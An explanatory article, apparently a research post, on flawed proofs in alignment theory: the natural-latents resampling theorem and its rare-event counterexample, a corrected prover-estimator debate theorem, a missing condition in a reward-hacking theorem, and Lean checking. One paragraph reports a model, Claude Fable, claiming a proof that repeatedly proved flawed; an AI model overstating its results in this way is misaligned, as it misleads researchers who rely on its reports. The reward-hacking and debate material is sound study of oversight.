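- **Redundancy:** either region alone is enough to work it out.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Bob's variable only has to meet the first, but that condition requires it to account for everything the two regions have in common. This includes the temperature, which can be read from either region, so Bob's variable determines the temperature.

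Alice also needs redundancy, which means that her variable must be readable from each region separately. This is because Bob might use the complete state of one region as his hidden variable, which trivially satisfies mediation.

The theorem still works if its conditions hold only approximately. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, either batch will usually show which side the coin favours. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other.

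Wentworth and Lorell also defined a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent. Each region must provide as much information about the variable as both regions together, but that information need not determine its value. For example, the temperature combined with an unrelated coin toss would qualify. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones, whose values follow from the observations, give cleaner guarantees.

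In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months on the problem and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. Thirteen days later, they posted *Natural Latents*, a rewrite of an older paper that used only the deterministic kind.

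### A theorem that fails for rare events

The proof depended on another of their theorems, from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). That theorem replaces the hidden variable with a random draw that depends only on the second observation. An observation's error is how much the other observation would add to what the first reveals about the hidden variable, measured by KL divergence. After the replacement, the second observation has no error. According to the theorem, if both errors were at most ε before the replacement, the first observation's error is at most 9ε afterwards.

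In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported a faulty step in a published proof and a counterexample in which almost all the probability falls on one outcome. The result fails in the same way in a simpler example. A house has a camera and a smoke alarm, and the hidden variable is whether there is a fire. On a tiny fraction m of nights, a fire appears on camera and sets off the alarm. On another fraction m, burnt toast sets off the alarm and the camera shows no fire. On the remaining nights, nothing happens. The camera always shows whether there is a fire, so its error is zero. When the alarm rings, fire and burnt toast are equally likely, so the alarm's error is 2m × ln 2 ≈ 1.39m.

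In a second version of the example, a coin toss replaces the fire. Whenever the alarm rings, someone tosses a coin, and the new variable is "yes" only if it lands heads. On a burnt-toast night, a person who heard the alarm gives "yes" a probability of 1/2. A person who sees only the camera gives it about m/2, because the alarm rarely rings when the camera shows nothing. The KL divergence depends on the log of the ratio of these probabilities, ln(1/m). The camera's new error is about m × (½ ln(1/m) + 0.15), so it shrinks more slowly than the alarm's old error as m falls.

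| Chance of a fire, m | New error ÷ old error, KL | New error ÷ old error, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 20.0 | 0.9 |

The ratio passes the theorem's limit of 9 once fires are rarer than about one night in 50 billion, and then keeps growing. (The theorem excluded probabilities of exactly zero, but replacing the zeros here with far smaller positive numbers barely changes the results.)

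The faulty proof first shrank all the errors by the same factor. It then assumed that small errors mean nearly equal probabilities, and on that basis replaced the KL divergence with an ordinary squared distance and finished with simple geometry. But the approximation needs the ratio of the probabilities to be close to 1, and shrinking doesn't change the ratio. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, divided by 1,000, become 0.0005 and 0.000005, so their difference is tiny but the first is still 100 times the second.

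### Warnings that looked like rounding errors

Wentworth and Lorell had already found similar counterexamples in their own numerical searches, but thought they were numerical errors. They had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step, and were running the searches only because they hoped to prove a tighter bound. One of the critics also assumed the counterexamples were numerical errors and spent a full day looking for a bug in the code.

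The suspicion was reasonable, because the theorem fails when some probabilities are extremely small, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it rounds 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to exactly 1. The published searches also seemed to support the theorem, suggesting a true limit of about 8. Gillen and Harwood eventually checked their example with software that manipulates exact expressions, although the software also sometimes lost precision without warning.

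After checking the example, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory. *Natural Latents* now has a note saying that the proof behind its shift to deterministic latents failed. This doesn't affect the main theorem, which is about deterministic latents from the start. It removes only the paper's argument that focusing on them sacrifices no generality.

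The alarm example does not refute the larger theorem about deterministic latents either. Whether there is a fire is a good deterministic latent, because the camera shows it and the alarm nearly always does. One of the two critics spent much of a week searching for a counterexample to the larger theorem and found none. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* gives a general upper limit by using a constant, or a copy of one observation, as the latent, but that limit can be large even when a perfect stochastic latent exists.

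On October 31, 2025, Lorell published a resampling theorem that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so a probability near zero cannot make it arbitrarily large. The theorem bounds each error after resampling by five times the sum of the original errors, including the error in mediation. Lorell was unsure whether to replace the KL divergence in the rest of the theory too.

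### Linked doubts in a debate

The first preprint on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice defends an answer and Bob gives probabilities for its subclaims, had an error in its main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026 and credited three new co-authors with the fix. The problem was the definition of a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims are slightly wrong. The original definition used conditional probabilities, which Bob gives for each subclaim after seeing randomly drawn answers to the earlier ones. The corrected one uses each subclaim's marginal, or overall, probability.

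Suppose a program counts as working if it passes most of 99 tests, and it would pass them all. Bob gives the program a 95% chance of passing each test, whatever the earlier results. The chance of 50 or more failures is then below one in 10³⁷, so the argument looks extremely stable.

But Bob could instead claim that there is a 9.9% chance that 50 tests, picked at random, will fail together. Each test still has a 95% chance of passing, but the program has a 9.9% chance of failing. The marginal definition requires an argument to withstand such linked doubts, and under it the error in the conclusion can be roughly twice the error in each subclaim. The conditional definition excludes them, because after one failure Bob gives the next test only a 50% chance of passing, which is no longer a slight error.

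The old theorem assumed that errors shrink at each level of an argument. The new one allows them to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but this weakens the training signal. If ρ is 2 and there are three levels, developers need on the order of 8 debates to get a useful signal. In the older kind of debate, where Bob might have to pick one of ten subclaims at random at each level, they would need about 1,000.

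The proof that a dishonest Alice cannot win still relies on the idea that Bob can give probabilities Alice cannot tell from the truth. The error also did not undermine the safety case sketch based on debate, which predates the protocol and leaves the evidence for stability blank. Guan and Hou's training experiment measured what models did, so its results do not depend on the theorem.

### A missing condition

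Skalse and colleagues' 2022 paper on reward hacking also contained a mistake, though a much smaller one. Its second theorem says that if a robot has only finitely many policies, there is always an unhackable proxy reward that doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reported in 2026 that the theorem needs an extra condition. The gap turned up during a check of whether the theorem would carry over to world models.

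The problem appears even when a robot has only two policies, cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen. Any proxy that doesn't score them equally either ranks them in the same order as the true reward or reverses the order, which makes it hackable.

Adding more policies does not help if they all lie on a line. Suppose the robot always cleans exactly one of the two rooms, and its policies differ only in how often it picks the attic. Every reward function then ranks the policies by that frequency, ranks them in the reverse order, or ranks them all equally. The original proof gradually changed the true reward into its opposite and stopped at the first tie between policies. When the policies lie on a line, a tie between any two means they all tie, so the resulting proxy is useless because it cannot distinguish between them.

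The extra condition is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Adding a policy that cleans the bedroom would satisfy it. The gradual change can then avoid the useless reward functions, as a person can walk around a pole but not a wall that divides a room. The rest of the proof is unchanged. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the omission a "minor oversight", which seems fair, since the visit counts of realistic sets of policies rarely lie on a line.

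### Checking proofs by machine

Anyone who had tried to write these proofs in Lean would have got stuck at the errors. The length of a proof is no longer a serious obstacle to formalizing it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found with the company's AI, Claude.

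Some alignment researchers already use Lean. Zhang's proof about Q-learning is an early example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Lean with exposing gaps in one author's understanding of earlier versions of their proof.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a proof, checked in Lean, that settled the larger question about natural latents. A good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does, and the best deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Other people soon used AI models to reduce this factor to 698 and then to 96. The factor in the failed proof was 9, and numerical tests suggest that the true figure is about 2.

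Another researcher had spent about two weeks trying to get the same result from Claude Fable. The model claimed to have a proof, but when the researcher asked it to formalise the proof, it found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the researcher gave up. Without Lean, it would have been hard to tell that attempt from Lorell's successful one. Researchers have not yet learned much from Lorell's proof. Lorell had not studied closely how it worked and declined to write it out in prose.

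People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. One researcher had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI before Lorell's proof appeared, and the proof established that version too with only minor additions. Another researcher extended the theorem to more than two observations, then noticed that the checked proof was about a weaker kind of latent. The proof only required that all but one of the observations together determine the latent, but the researcher had meant that any single observation should be enough.

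Even a correct proof of the intended statement can rest on a false modelling assumption. Lean could verify that an honest debater can win if the arguments are stable, but only experiments can show whether debaters' real arguments are stable. Lean could also verify that the temperature variable in Alice's model of a gas is a function of the hidden variable in Bob's if both models make the same predictions, but not that a person and an AI make the same predictions. An AI that understood the gas better than people do would make different ones.
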